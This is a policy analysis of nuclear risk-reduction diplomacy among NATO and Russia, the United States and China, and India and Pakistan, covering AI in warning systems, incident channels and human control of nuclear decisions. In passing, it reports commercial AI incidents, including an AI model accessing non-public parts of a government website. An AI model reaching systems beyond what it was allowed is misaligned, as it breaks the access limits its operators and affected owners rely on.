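Russian officials judge NATO by its capabilities more than its stated intentions. NATO had 16 members when it signed the Founding Act and has 32 now. It bombed Yugoslavia without the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and later put missile defences in Romania and Poland. Russian officials argue that NATO's assurances that none of this is aimed at Russia could change quickly under a new government, while the bases and missiles will be there for decades. They also complain that NATO ended practical cooperation in 2014, when the two sides most needed to understand each other. In talks confined to AI, as they see it, NATO would ask Russia to explain its warning software while continuing to improve the conventional weapons that worry Russia.

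The point about capabilities is strong, and American planners reason the same way about China. But it does not justify invading a neighbour, and the invasion made Russia's problem worse by bringing Finland and Sweden into NATO.

Poland and the Baltic states base their argument on Russia's conduct during the talks. In the Founding Act, Russia promised to respect the sovereignty of all states. It then fought Georgia, and NATO resumed talks within a year. It seized Crimea, and the Council met again two years later. These governments believe Moscow learned that the penalty for aggression is temporary. The December 2021 draft would also have removed allied troops from their territory. They regard the Founding Act as a restraint that only NATO observed. UNN's *NATO-Russia Council officially ceased to exist* reports that Sikorski said successive Polish governments had sought the Council's end. By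 the same argument, if nuclear threats over Kaliningrad win Russia a new forum, it will make more of them.

This argument is convincing against another standing council with a broad political agenda, but much weaker against a communication line between military headquarters, because officers can ask whether a missile has gone astray without conceding anything about Ukraine or Estonia. NATO's stated policy, which needs every member's consent, is to keep such channels open. Patterson thinks limited engagement, such as arms control, may also have a place after the war.

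### Who would speak for NATO?

NATO's secretary general can tell Russia only what 32 governments have agreed, and he controls no nuclear weapons. The American and French presidents and the British prime minister each decide on the use of their own country's weapons. France does not belong to the Nuclear Planning Group, where the other allies discuss nuclear policy. NATO could therefore describe the AI in its shared cloud, but it could not vouch for a French or American warning system. Diplomacy with Russia is also divided. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, Rutte said in June 2026 that NATO was taking no part in the European Union's attempts to establish contact with the Kremlin. By October, President Emmanuel Macron was reportedly planning a direct French channel.

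The three nuclear members have a common text on human control, at least, in their joint paper of 2022. They could present it to Russia together and explain what they mean by "critical" actions.

Limits on weapons are far more contentious. Britain and France together have about 515 warheads, and adding the American ones brings the total to about 4,215, close to Russia's 4,400. If a treaty gave Russia and the United States equal numbers, Russia would also face the British and French weapons. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that their forces, though independent, could be coordinated, which strengthens Russia's argument for counting them. The two governments reply that their arsenals are already small, that the United States does not command them, and that the largest nuclear powers should cut first. Russia has given way on this before. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov offered to reduce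 Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to the number that Britain and France had. NATO refused, and the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet missiles of that class left out British and French forces.

There is a good reason to include Britain in talks about false alarms, where the number of warheads hardly matters. British and American submarines carry the same type of Trident missile, so a Russian radar crew that detected one rising from the Atlantic could not tell from the missile which country had fired it.

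France in 1976 and Britain in 1977 each agreed with the Soviet Union to give notice of nuclear accidents that might be misread. The military agreements that Russia cancelled in December 2025 all dated from 1989 or later, so these two were not among them. France or Britain could propose adding failures of AI warning software to its agreement without first persuading the other 31 NATO allies.

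## United States and China: separate tracks for AI, crises and nuclear arms

The United States and China have no agreement on nuclear accidents that they could extend to failures of AI warning software, as Britain and France could extend theirs with Russia. They have also never had a standing nuclear dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow. They handle the subjects on three separate tracks, with diplomats responsible for nuclear arms, military officers for crises and economic officials for AI. By late 2026 only the crisis and AI tracks had a working forum.

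### Why no standing nuclear dialogue developed

American and Soviet officials began their long series of nuclear arms talks in 1969, when the two arsenals were becoming roughly equal and each side had something to trade. China has never been in that position. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The larger figures include retired warheads, but without them the American stockpile is about 3,700, still roughly six times China's. Beijing says the two largest powers should cut deeply before anyone asks China to join them. That argument is weakening, because the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but the gap will still be large.

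Another reason is China's no-first-use policy. Since its first nuclear test in October 1964, China has said that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. Its officials conclude that the danger comes mainly from states that make no such promise. When Americans propose hotlines and launch notices, Chinese officials tend to reply by proposing a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. Washington refuses, partly because it wants to keep the option of using them first to defend its allies. Many American planners also doubt that China would keep its promise if it were losing a war over Taiwan.

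If China adopted launch on warning, a false alarm could lead it to break the promise by using nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating. This weakness in the promise matters more as warning systems become automated.

Chinese officials also think that transparency favours the stronger side. Suppose a state has 100 long-range missiles and its rival can find and destroy half of them. The state then agrees to exchange detailed data on its bases, and the rival learns enough to destroy 90, leaving ten. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each incoming missile and they worked well, it could stop eleven, so a state with only ten missiles left could lose its deterrent. A state with 1,000 missiles that lost the same proportion would still have 100, far too many for the interceptors to stop,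 and would keep its deterrent.

This is a good reason for China to keep its missile locations secret, but not to withhold how its officers check an alarm, since that information would not help anyone find a missile. Secrecy also hurts China, because American planners who cannot see what it is building tend to plan for the worst. China does accept some openness where it trusts the other side. Since 2009, it has had an agreement with Russia to notify each other of ballistic missile launches.

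### Nuclear arms: one consultation, then Taiwan

From 2011, the two governments held a Strategic Security Dialogue that covered nuclear weapons along with cyber operations, space and encounters at sea. It lapsed after Barack Obama left office.

The next attempt came on 6 November 2023, when Mallory Stewart of the State Department and Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, met in Washington for a consultation on arms control and non-proliferation. The Americans asked China to be more open about its nuclear build-up and proposed practical steps to reduce risk. Six months later, American officials complained that China had neither given a substantive reply nor agreed to a second meeting.

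On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it had suspended discussion of a new round of arms control talks. It blamed repeated American arms sales to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and said Washington would have to respect China's core interests before talks could continue. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's example in making arms control depend on the rest of the relationship.

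Both governments were describing linkage, but Beijing lost very little by it. Russia gave up inspections and data that its own planners had used for years. China suspended talks that had met only once, had no next session scheduled, and covered a subject it had been reluctant to discuss. Washington could not threaten an equivalent loss in return.

Ten weeks after the suspension, on 25 September 2024, China fired a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean since 1980. It told the United States beforehand, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. China was evidently willing to prevent a misunderstanding about a launch even while it refused talks. But it gave the notice as a courtesy, and no agreement requires it to do so for future launches.

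The consultation does not appear to have resumed. The best opening since then is the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Putin and Xi promised in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry reported the pledge, so Beijing cannot easily call it an American interpretation. The pledge commits China to discussing risks but not the size of its arsenal, which is probably why China could accept it.

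### AI: the Geneva meeting

Talks on AI began at the same time as the nuclear consultation and for a while went slightly better. Days before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge but agreed that their governments would talk about AI.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, a senior diplomat responsible for relations with North America, led the Chinese side. During part of the meeting, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology. Both sides called the talks candid, but they did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

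### The Lima sentence and how it came about

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and in their accounts of the meeting both governments affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement remains the only common text on AI and nuclear weapons that the two governments have produced.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials describe how the United States came to promise that it would not use AI to make decisions about using nuclear weapons. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended restricting AI's role in these decisions. Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission and was then at the White House, suggested that the government make the promise publicly. Pentagon officials found the idea strange and asked why anyone would do that. McGuire thinks the promise slipped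 into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because officials had bigger things to argue about.

According to Pranay Vaddi, then in charge of arms control at the National Security Council, the Americans spent a couple of years trying to get a similar statement from China. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that Beijing had resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months before it agreed. The sentence it accepted was much simpler than the American original and covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

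Neither official explains why China agreed. A likely reason is that the sentence required it to give up almost nothing. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and keeps them under tight political control, so it has little use for a machine that could launch them on its own. The sentence also revealed nothing about the number or location of Chinese missiles.

Vaddi counts it as a win when the US and Chinese accounts of a meeting contain the same sentence, but he would not call this one an agreement. McGuire warns against reading it as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications. He thinks such a ban would be a serious mistake because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning.

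In Vaddi's view, the next step would be to find out how each military is using AI, which both keep secret. In November 2024 the two governments had no forum for asking. China had suspended the nuclear consultation four months earlier, the Geneva talks had not continued, and Biden had two months left in office.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nearly nine years. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He mentioned development and governance but not weapons. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai were hopeful, and their *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting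 with making the handling of AI more pragmatic.

The presidents also said they would build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In this phrase, strategic stability covers the whole relationship, including trade, drugs and Taiwan, and not just nuclear forces. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that the two countries define the term differently. When Chinese officials say they are working on strategic stability with the United States, they may not mean that anyone is discussing nuclear weapons.

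The visit produced new economic bodies, including a Board of Trade for goods that neither side considers sensitive. According to the same analysis, this arrangement seemed to exclude AI and military technology. Within four months, however, AI had become a subject for trade negotiators.

### Washington, September 2026

Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles China's trade negotiations, in New York. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the discussion as part of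 economic and trade consultations.

The presidents approved the idea a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. Both set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, without mentioning military or nuclear uses. But the American text calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI), the term the Trump administration had just adopted, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said the presidents had agreed on the new term, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Chinese statements kept using the old one.

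Trump coined the term because he dislikes the words "artificial intelligence", so the difference may only be a matter of taste, but it could still cause trouble in a channel for reporting incidents. A program that sorts radar tracks is AI by any ordinary definition, but few engineers would call it super intelligence. If it misread a missile test, American and Chinese duty officers might reasonably disagree about whether the channel covered the fault.

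It is also unclear what counts as an "incident". The channel followed several widely reported failures of commercial AI, including one in June in which an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government website. Lonergan adds that China treats AI as a risk to the ruling party's security as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore want to report, or complain about, events that Washington would regard as free speech. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, what either side would have to report or what should happen after an alert. Outside experts have suggested thresholds, but neither government has published any.

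Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. They cannot be enforced or verified and do not limit what either country may develop, so both countries can easily accept or abandon them. The US-Soviet agreements of 1963 and 1971 were also short and unverified, but they lasted because both militaries found them useful. The two governments had at least settled what kind of equipment would carry the messages and which kinds of accident to report.

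### Crises: the military talks

The military track is the oldest. The two countries have had an agreement to consult each other about safety at sea since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. In 2014 they added understandings on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet.

China has often cut these contacts when it was angry, which is when they would be most useful. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Biden and Xi restored the talks in November 2023.

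Some of this is tactical, but Chinese officers also have a substantive objection. They say the surest way to avoid collisions near China is for American forces to stay away, and that rules for close encounters make it safer for the Americans to keep coming. American officers reply that they operate lawfully in international waters and airspace and will continue to do so with or without rules.

The US and Chinese militaries first held a working group on crisis communication in October 2020, by video. The group, now called the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. According to the Chinese defence ministry's account, printed in the state newspaper Global Times (2026), the two sides discussed how to carry out the presidents' agreements, strengthen communication, and avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. The account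 mentions neither AI nor nuclear weapons. The officers may have discussed either in private, but the group normally deals with ships, aircraft and telephone calls.

Unlike the AI talks, however, the group brings together military officers to discuss how one side might misread the other. They could ask how each side's software classifies an approaching drone without turning the meeting into nuclear talks.

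### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third substantial meeting of the year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on limits to the military use of AI, and he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him at length.

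He described the agreement in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. A drone that picks out a supply truck and attacks it has made a military decision, so the first version would require a human to take part. The other two would not, because attacking one truck is hardly a major operation. Taken literally, the first version also implies that AI will make military decisions. Every version that mentions people requires only that they be "involved", a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi had used in Lima.

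Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks that Reuters quotes. A nuclear strike would be a major military operation, so his account covers a launch by implication, but the Lima sentence already covers that. His account does not cover the software that detects and assesses an attack, because that software launches nothing. If China did agree that a person must take part before any major operation, the promise would go beyond the Lima sentence by also covering conventional operations, such as a large conventional missile strike on American bases in Japan.

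The Chinese account is much vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua did not present this as something they had agreed. Xi had said nearly the same thing in Washington in September. Nothing in the passage is specific to the military. In Xinhua's longer Korean-language account, Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation.

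The White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026) presents the trip first as an economic success. Reuters relied on Bessent's interview for its account of the military understanding. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports a looser result, in which the presidents agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. It also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

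Vaddi's test for a diplomatic success with China was whether both governments' accounts contained the same sentence. The Lima statement passes, but the Shenzhen understanding does not, because the Chinese account has no sentence about military decisions. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to Xi's familiar line about human control. The first is possible, but China was willing to publish a sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024, so its silence in 2026 needs some explanation. Until Beijing confirms the understanding, it is safer to treat it as one side's report of a conversation. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

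### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the AI exchange planned for November took place. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue. He may have meant a first session or only the September decision. The second reading fits better with EconoTimes's report six days later that the exchange was still due and that the governments had announced no separate date for it.

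The presidents then discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their governments could count that as the exchange. But the presidents also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, so their conversation would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

Neither government appears to have named the head of its delegation. Bessent and He Lifeng are the most likely to lead the delegations, since Bessent has done most of the talking for Washington and He was his counterpart in New York. Bessent expected the talks to cover alerts about serious incidents, checks on advanced systems before their release, and human authority over consequential decisions. The last item could include the decision to use nuclear weapons, but he did not mention it. China's public summary listed none of the three items. There is no public sign that either side planned to discuss nuclear command.

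| Format | Subject | Who takes part | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Security Dialogue, 2011 | Nuclear, cyber, space and maritime issues | Diplomats and military officers | Lapsed after the Obama administration |
| Arms control consultation, 2023 | Nuclear arms and non-proliferation | Diplomats | Met once; China suspended it in July 2024 |
| Intergovernmental AI talks, 2024 | Risks and governance of AI | Diplomats and technology officials | Met once, in Geneva |
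| SI Dialogue (China calls it the AI Dialogue), 2026 | Risks and benefits of AI | Economic officials, so far as is known | Next exchange due in November 2026; not clear whether it took place |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Notices of serious AI incidents | Not announced | Agreed in September 2026; thresholds not published |
| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | Avoiding military misunderstandings | Military officers | Fourth meeting in November 2026 |
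| Three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, 2026 | Reducing nuclear risks, with Russia | Not announced | Promised in Shenzhen; no date |

### What it means that economic officials lead on AI

There are sensible reasons for assigning the AI talks to Bessent and He. Both have direct access to their presidents, and their channel has continued through disputes that stopped others. In August 2024, a month after China suspended the nuclear consultation over Taiwan, American and Chinese financial officials met in Shanghai as planned. Economic ministries are also reasonable contacts for AI accidents, since companies build the most capable systems and the accidents so far have involved commercial models getting into computers they should not have entered.

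Economic officials have their own form of linkage, however. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI was unrelated to competition, but in the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The meeting went ahead despite the restrictions, which is encouraging. But the tariff truce was due to expire in January, and if it collapsed, the AI talks would be an obvious thing for either side to suspend. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that bold joint action is very difficult because they value AI for global competition.

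A harder problem is authority. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and on which He Lifeng does not sit. The US Treasury has no part in American early warning. If Chinese warning software mistook an American missile test for an attack, Treasury officials on the incident channel would have to find someone at Strategic Command who knew about the test and could confirm it to a foreign government. Chinese economic officials would have to persuade officers who have no duty to listen to them. All this would have to happen before the missile was due to land. The telephone links between presidents and defence ministries would be quicker, if someone in Beijing answered.

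The incident channel might work better a day or a week after an incident, when there would be time to explain what had gone wrong. Even then, the explanation would come from the wrong ministries. China might also refuse to admit that a military system had failed, especially to officials negotiating over chips.

A useful delegation would need people who understand warning systems and people who understand the software, so putting nuclear diplomats in charge of everything would not solve this either. Vaddi admits that he cannot keep up with McGuire in a conversation about what AI can and cannot do for nuclear policy, and says the same is true of many of his colleagues. The Soviet-American commissions of the 1970s mixed diplomats with weapons specialists for a similar reason.

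A separate nuclear forum would suit such a delegation best, but China has avoided one for decades and could readily cite Taiwan as a reason to suspend any it joined. China has agreed to the AI dialogue, does not regard it as a concession on nuclear arms, and has accepted "risks" as its subject without restricting which risks. Each side could add an officer from its warning forces to the next meeting without renaming it. The Chinese officer would probably say little at first, and American negotiators may prefer to keep the officers out in case one says something that disrupts the trade talks.

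Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to Reuters, they still have to settle the import duties and the tariff truce at that meeting.

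## India and Pakistan: agreements that run without a dialogue

American and Chinese officials have agreed to report AI incidents to each other but have not said publicly which ones. India and Pakistan, by contrast, have several nuclear agreements, some with very precise terms, but no talks in which to discuss them. Their nuclear experts last met in December 2012, and in May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. Their diplomats still exchanged lists of nuclear sites on 1 January 2026, as they do every New Year's Day. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed this in *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

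In August 2026 S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, told Parliament which contacts with Pakistan still worked. The Daily Observer's *India-Pakistan maintain functional ties through DGMO talks* (2026) gives his examples: talks between the two countries' heads of military operations, advance notice of ballistic missile tests, and the lists of nuclear sites and of prisoners. He did not mention the 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents or the hotline between the foreign ministries.

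### What the agreements require

In the mid-1980s Pakistani leaders feared that India would bomb their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The two countries' leaders agreed in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and their governments signed a written agreement on 31 December 1988. Each country promises not to damage the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. Every 1 January, each gives the other the latitude and longitude of its own installations.

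Nobody checks the lists, and neither government publishes them. After the first exchange, in 1992, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving something out. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and other installations that hold nuclear material. Taken literally, this includes warhead stores, but few analysts believe either country lists those. The agreement does not cover air bases or command bunkers that hold no nuclear material.

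The Lahore memorandum of 21 February 1999 was far more ambitious. Nine months after both countries tested nuclear weapons, their foreign secretaries promised to consult on security concepts and nuclear doctrines, which amounts to strategic dialogue. They also promised to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and to report immediately any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could start a nuclear war. Experts were to settle the details by mid-1999, but by then the two armies were fighting at Kargil, in the mountains of Kashmir, because Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control that divides the territory.

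India and Pakistan turned their promise about missile tests into an agreement with rules only on 3 October 2005. Each side must give at least three days' notice of a five-day period in which it plans to launch. It must also keep the launch site at least 40 kilometres, and the planned point of impact at least 75 kilometres, from the border and the Line of Control. The rules cover ballistic missiles fired from land or sea at targets on the surface, but not cruise missiles, which fly under power through the atmosphere, or missiles launched from aircraft. In August 2005, days after experts had agreed on the terms but before the agreement was signed, Pakistan tested its first Babur cruise missile without telling India, and correctly pointed out that it had no duty to.

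Under the agreement of 21 February 2007, each country must notify the other immediately of an accident with its nuclear weapons that could spread radiation across the border or lead to nuclear war. The governments extended it for five years in 2012 and again in 2017. They don't appear to have announced another extension when that term ended in February 2022, so it is unclear whether the agreement is still in force. *Beyond Arms Control*, a monograph from the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, says the two countries have no nuclear risk-reduction agreement beyond the "minimal" one of 2005. That may suggest the 2007 agreement has lapsed, but the evidence is weak because the monograph also omits the 1988 agreement.

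The military hotline dates from 1971. It connects the two armies' directors general of military operations (DGMOs), whose staffs have long used it for routine weekly calls. The two governments agreed on the foreign secretaries' hotline in June 2004, specifically to prevent nuclear misunderstandings.

| Arrangement | Main gap | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| No attack on nuclear facilities, 1988 | Command posts and air bases; nobody checks the lists | Lists exchanged on 1 January 2026 |
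| Lahore memorandum, 1999 | No procedures or deadlines | No expert consultations since 2012 |
| Notice of missile tests, 2005 | Cruise missiles and missiles launched from aircraft | Still operating in August 2026, according to India |
| Nuclear accidents, 2007 | Accidents with conventional weapons | Last announced extension ended in February 2022 |
| DGMO hotline, 1971 | Connects armies, not nuclear commands | In use |
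| Foreign secretaries' hotline, agreed in 2004 | Depends on the two officials being willing to talk | Unclear |

### The expert talks and how they ended

The talks that led to the 2005 and 2007 agreements began in New Delhi in June 2004 as part of a "composite dialogue", in which separate groups of officials discussed Kashmir, terrorism, trade and other subjects in parallel. In that first round, two years after the countries had nearly gone to war, their nuclear experts described each other's nuclear capabilities as a factor for stability. The experts met four more times by October 2007.

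In November 2008, ten gunmen from the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked Mumbai and killed 166 people. India halted the composite dialogue, and the nuclear experts did not meet again until December 2011, in Islamabad. That meeting's main result was a recommendation to extend the accidents agreement. The experts held their seventh and last round in New Delhi on 28 December 2012.

Within two weeks, soldiers had died in clashes on the Line of Control, and nobody arranged an eighth round. The best chance of one came in December 2015, when the two governments agreed to start a broad new dialogue that would include peace and security. On 2 January 2016 gunmen attacked the Indian air base at Pathankot. The foreign secretaries' meeting planned for that month never took place.

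In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India responded by bombing what it called a militant training camp at Balakot, in Pakistan. Business Standard recounts that relations deteriorated further in August 2019, when India withdrew Jammu and Kashmir's special powers. Pakistan then downgraded diplomatic relations, according to The Tribune's *We really take no cognisance*. By then the two countries were no longer holding nuclear talks. The Mumbai attacks had interrupted them, and the attacks at Pathankot and Pulwama kept them from resuming.

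### Why the agreements survived

The surviving agreements require very little of either government. A diplomat hands over a list or a ministry sends a notice, and no minister has to meet a counterpart in public.

The nuclear lists are also useless as leverage. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, in April 2025, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers and had survived several wars since 1960. Pakistan depends heavily on those rivers, so the suspension was a real threat. Pakistan answered that it had the right to suspend every agreement between the two countries. Yet neither country stopped exchanging the nuclear lists, presumably because doing so would have hurt both about equally. The suspension of the Indus treaty suggests that age alone does not protect an agreement. If one side comes to need it much more than the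 other, the other side has reason to use it as leverage in other disputes.

### Each government's terms for talking

India's condition for dialogue is an end to terrorism. Jaishankar told Parliament in August that relations with Pakistan could progress only in an environment "free of terror, hostility and violence", according to Odisha Diary's *Relation with Pakistan can move ahead only in terror-free environment* (2026). Prime Minister Narendra Modi has said that terror and talks cannot go together, and that any talks with Pakistan will be about terrorism and the part of Kashmir that Pakistan holds.

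Indian ministers believe that under the old pattern of attack, pause and renewed talks, attacks carried little penalty. In October 2026 Jaishankar said that terrorism would now bring consequences instead of renewed talks, according to Prokerala's *Terrorism would now invite consequences, not return to talks after pause* (2026). India's policy since the 2025 conflict also includes "not yielding to nuclear blackmail", according to Nagaland Post's *India following 5-point approach to combat terrorism* (2025). Agreeing to nuclear talks soon after a crisis could look like yielding to such blackmail.

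Pakistan says it is ready to discuss all outstanding disputes, including Jammu and Kashmir, which it calls the core dispute. It denies any part in the Pahalgam attack and offered to join a neutral investigation of it. It also accuses India of supporting militants in Pakistan's Balochistan province. Since 1998 Pakistan has proposed a "strategic restraint regime" that would combine nuclear and missile restraint with a balance of conventional forces and the settlement of disputes. India rejects the proposal, partly because it also needs its forces to deter China.

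India makes talks depend on Pakistan's conduct, and Pakistan wants progress on Kashmir alongside progress on anything else. The composite dialogue worked around this linkage for a few years by discussing Kashmir and terrorism in parallel, in separate meetings.

India's argument is strong against a summit or a grand political dialogue, but weaker against a yearly meeting of technical experts. India already notifies Pakistan of its missile tests and could send someone to discuss whether the notices are adequate. Indian officials might reply that a meeting would attract more publicity than a notice.

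### A missile launched by accident

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile took off during what India later called routine maintenance. The Pakistani military said that its air defence centre detected the missile inside India at 6.43 p.m. The missile then turned towards Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6.50 p.m., after flying 124 kilometres over Pakistani territory. It carried no live warhead, and nobody died.

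Neither government has disclosed any Indian warning during those seven minutes. The Pakistani military described the intrusion publicly on 10 March. India acknowledged it on 11 March, two days after the launch, and said it deeply regretted the accident. Pakistan asked why India had not informed it immediately. The DGMO hotline was working, so India could have sent word the same evening. An Indian inquiry blamed officers for departing from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them that August.

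None of the agreements clearly obliged India to call. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and its last announced term had ended about two weeks earlier. The Lahore promise to report any accidental or unexplained incident that could start a nuclear war fits best. But it sets no deadline, and India could have argued that an unarmed missile created no such risk.

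Pakistani officers were lucky that a ceasefire had held along the Line of Control for a year, that only one missile was coming, and that they could follow it for several minutes as it headed for nothing of military importance. The following January, the two governments exchanged their nuclear lists as usual, Aaj English TV reported.

### The conflict of May 2025

Three years later, India fired missiles deliberately. On 7 May 2025, in response to the Pahalgam attack, it struck nine sites that it described as terrorist bases, according to Lokmat Times. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians. Jaishankar told a parliamentary committee that the Indian DGMO informed Pakistan only after the strikes, according to The Week's *Op Sindoor halted only after DGMO talks at Pak's request* (2025). The message came too late to help Pakistani radar crews identify the incoming weapons, but it could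 still help their commanders judge what India intended.

The fighting spread over the next three days. Early on 10 May, Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Modi later told Parliament that several bases were still "in the ICU", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM addressing Lok Sabha during special discussion on Operation Sindoor*. That morning the Pakistani military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister soon said no meeting was planned. The announcement may have been a nuclear signal or just confusion, and Indian officers had no forum for asking which it was.

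The strike on Nur Khan did not breach the 1988 agreement, because an air base is not a nuclear installation. Rumours also spread that India had hit the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, where many analysts think Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti denied the strike at a press conference and thanked the reporter for telling him that there was a nuclear installation there. He was evidently joking, but the joke makes sense only if the site is missing from the list that Pakistan gives India every January, in which case Pakistan can't expect the agreement to protect it.

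The DGMO hotline helped end the conflict. Pakistan's DGMO called his Indian counterpart on the afternoon of 10 May, and they agreed to stop fighting that day. The Indian government says the two officers arranged this directly, according to Daily Excelsior's *Pak DGMO Approached Indian Counterpart For Cessation Of Military Activities*. New India Samachar (2025), an Indian government magazine, presents the call as the result of India's strikes on the 9th and 10th. Donald Trump says he brokered the ceasefire, and Pakistan has thanked him for it. These accounts are partly compatible, since American pressure could have prompted a call that the two armies then handled themselves.

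### Thirty to forty-five seconds

In July 2025, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile India fired at Nur Khan was nuclear. He did not explain the figure, but simple geometry gives a similar one.

A radar on the ground cannot see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. For a radar antenna *h* metres high and a missile flying at *m* metres, the greatest distance in kilometres is roughly:

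4.1 × (√*h* + √*m*)

With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 15 metres, the radar's detection range is about 34 kilometres. A BrahMos flying at 0.9 kilometres per second would cover that distance in 38 seconds. India has not published the missile's actual path, and hills would shorten the warning further. The stray missile in 2022 flew at about 12,000 metres, where the same radar could in principle have detected it from about 470 kilometres away. This difference in altitude explains why Pakistan had minutes of warning in 2022 but, if Sanaullah is right, only seconds in the other case.

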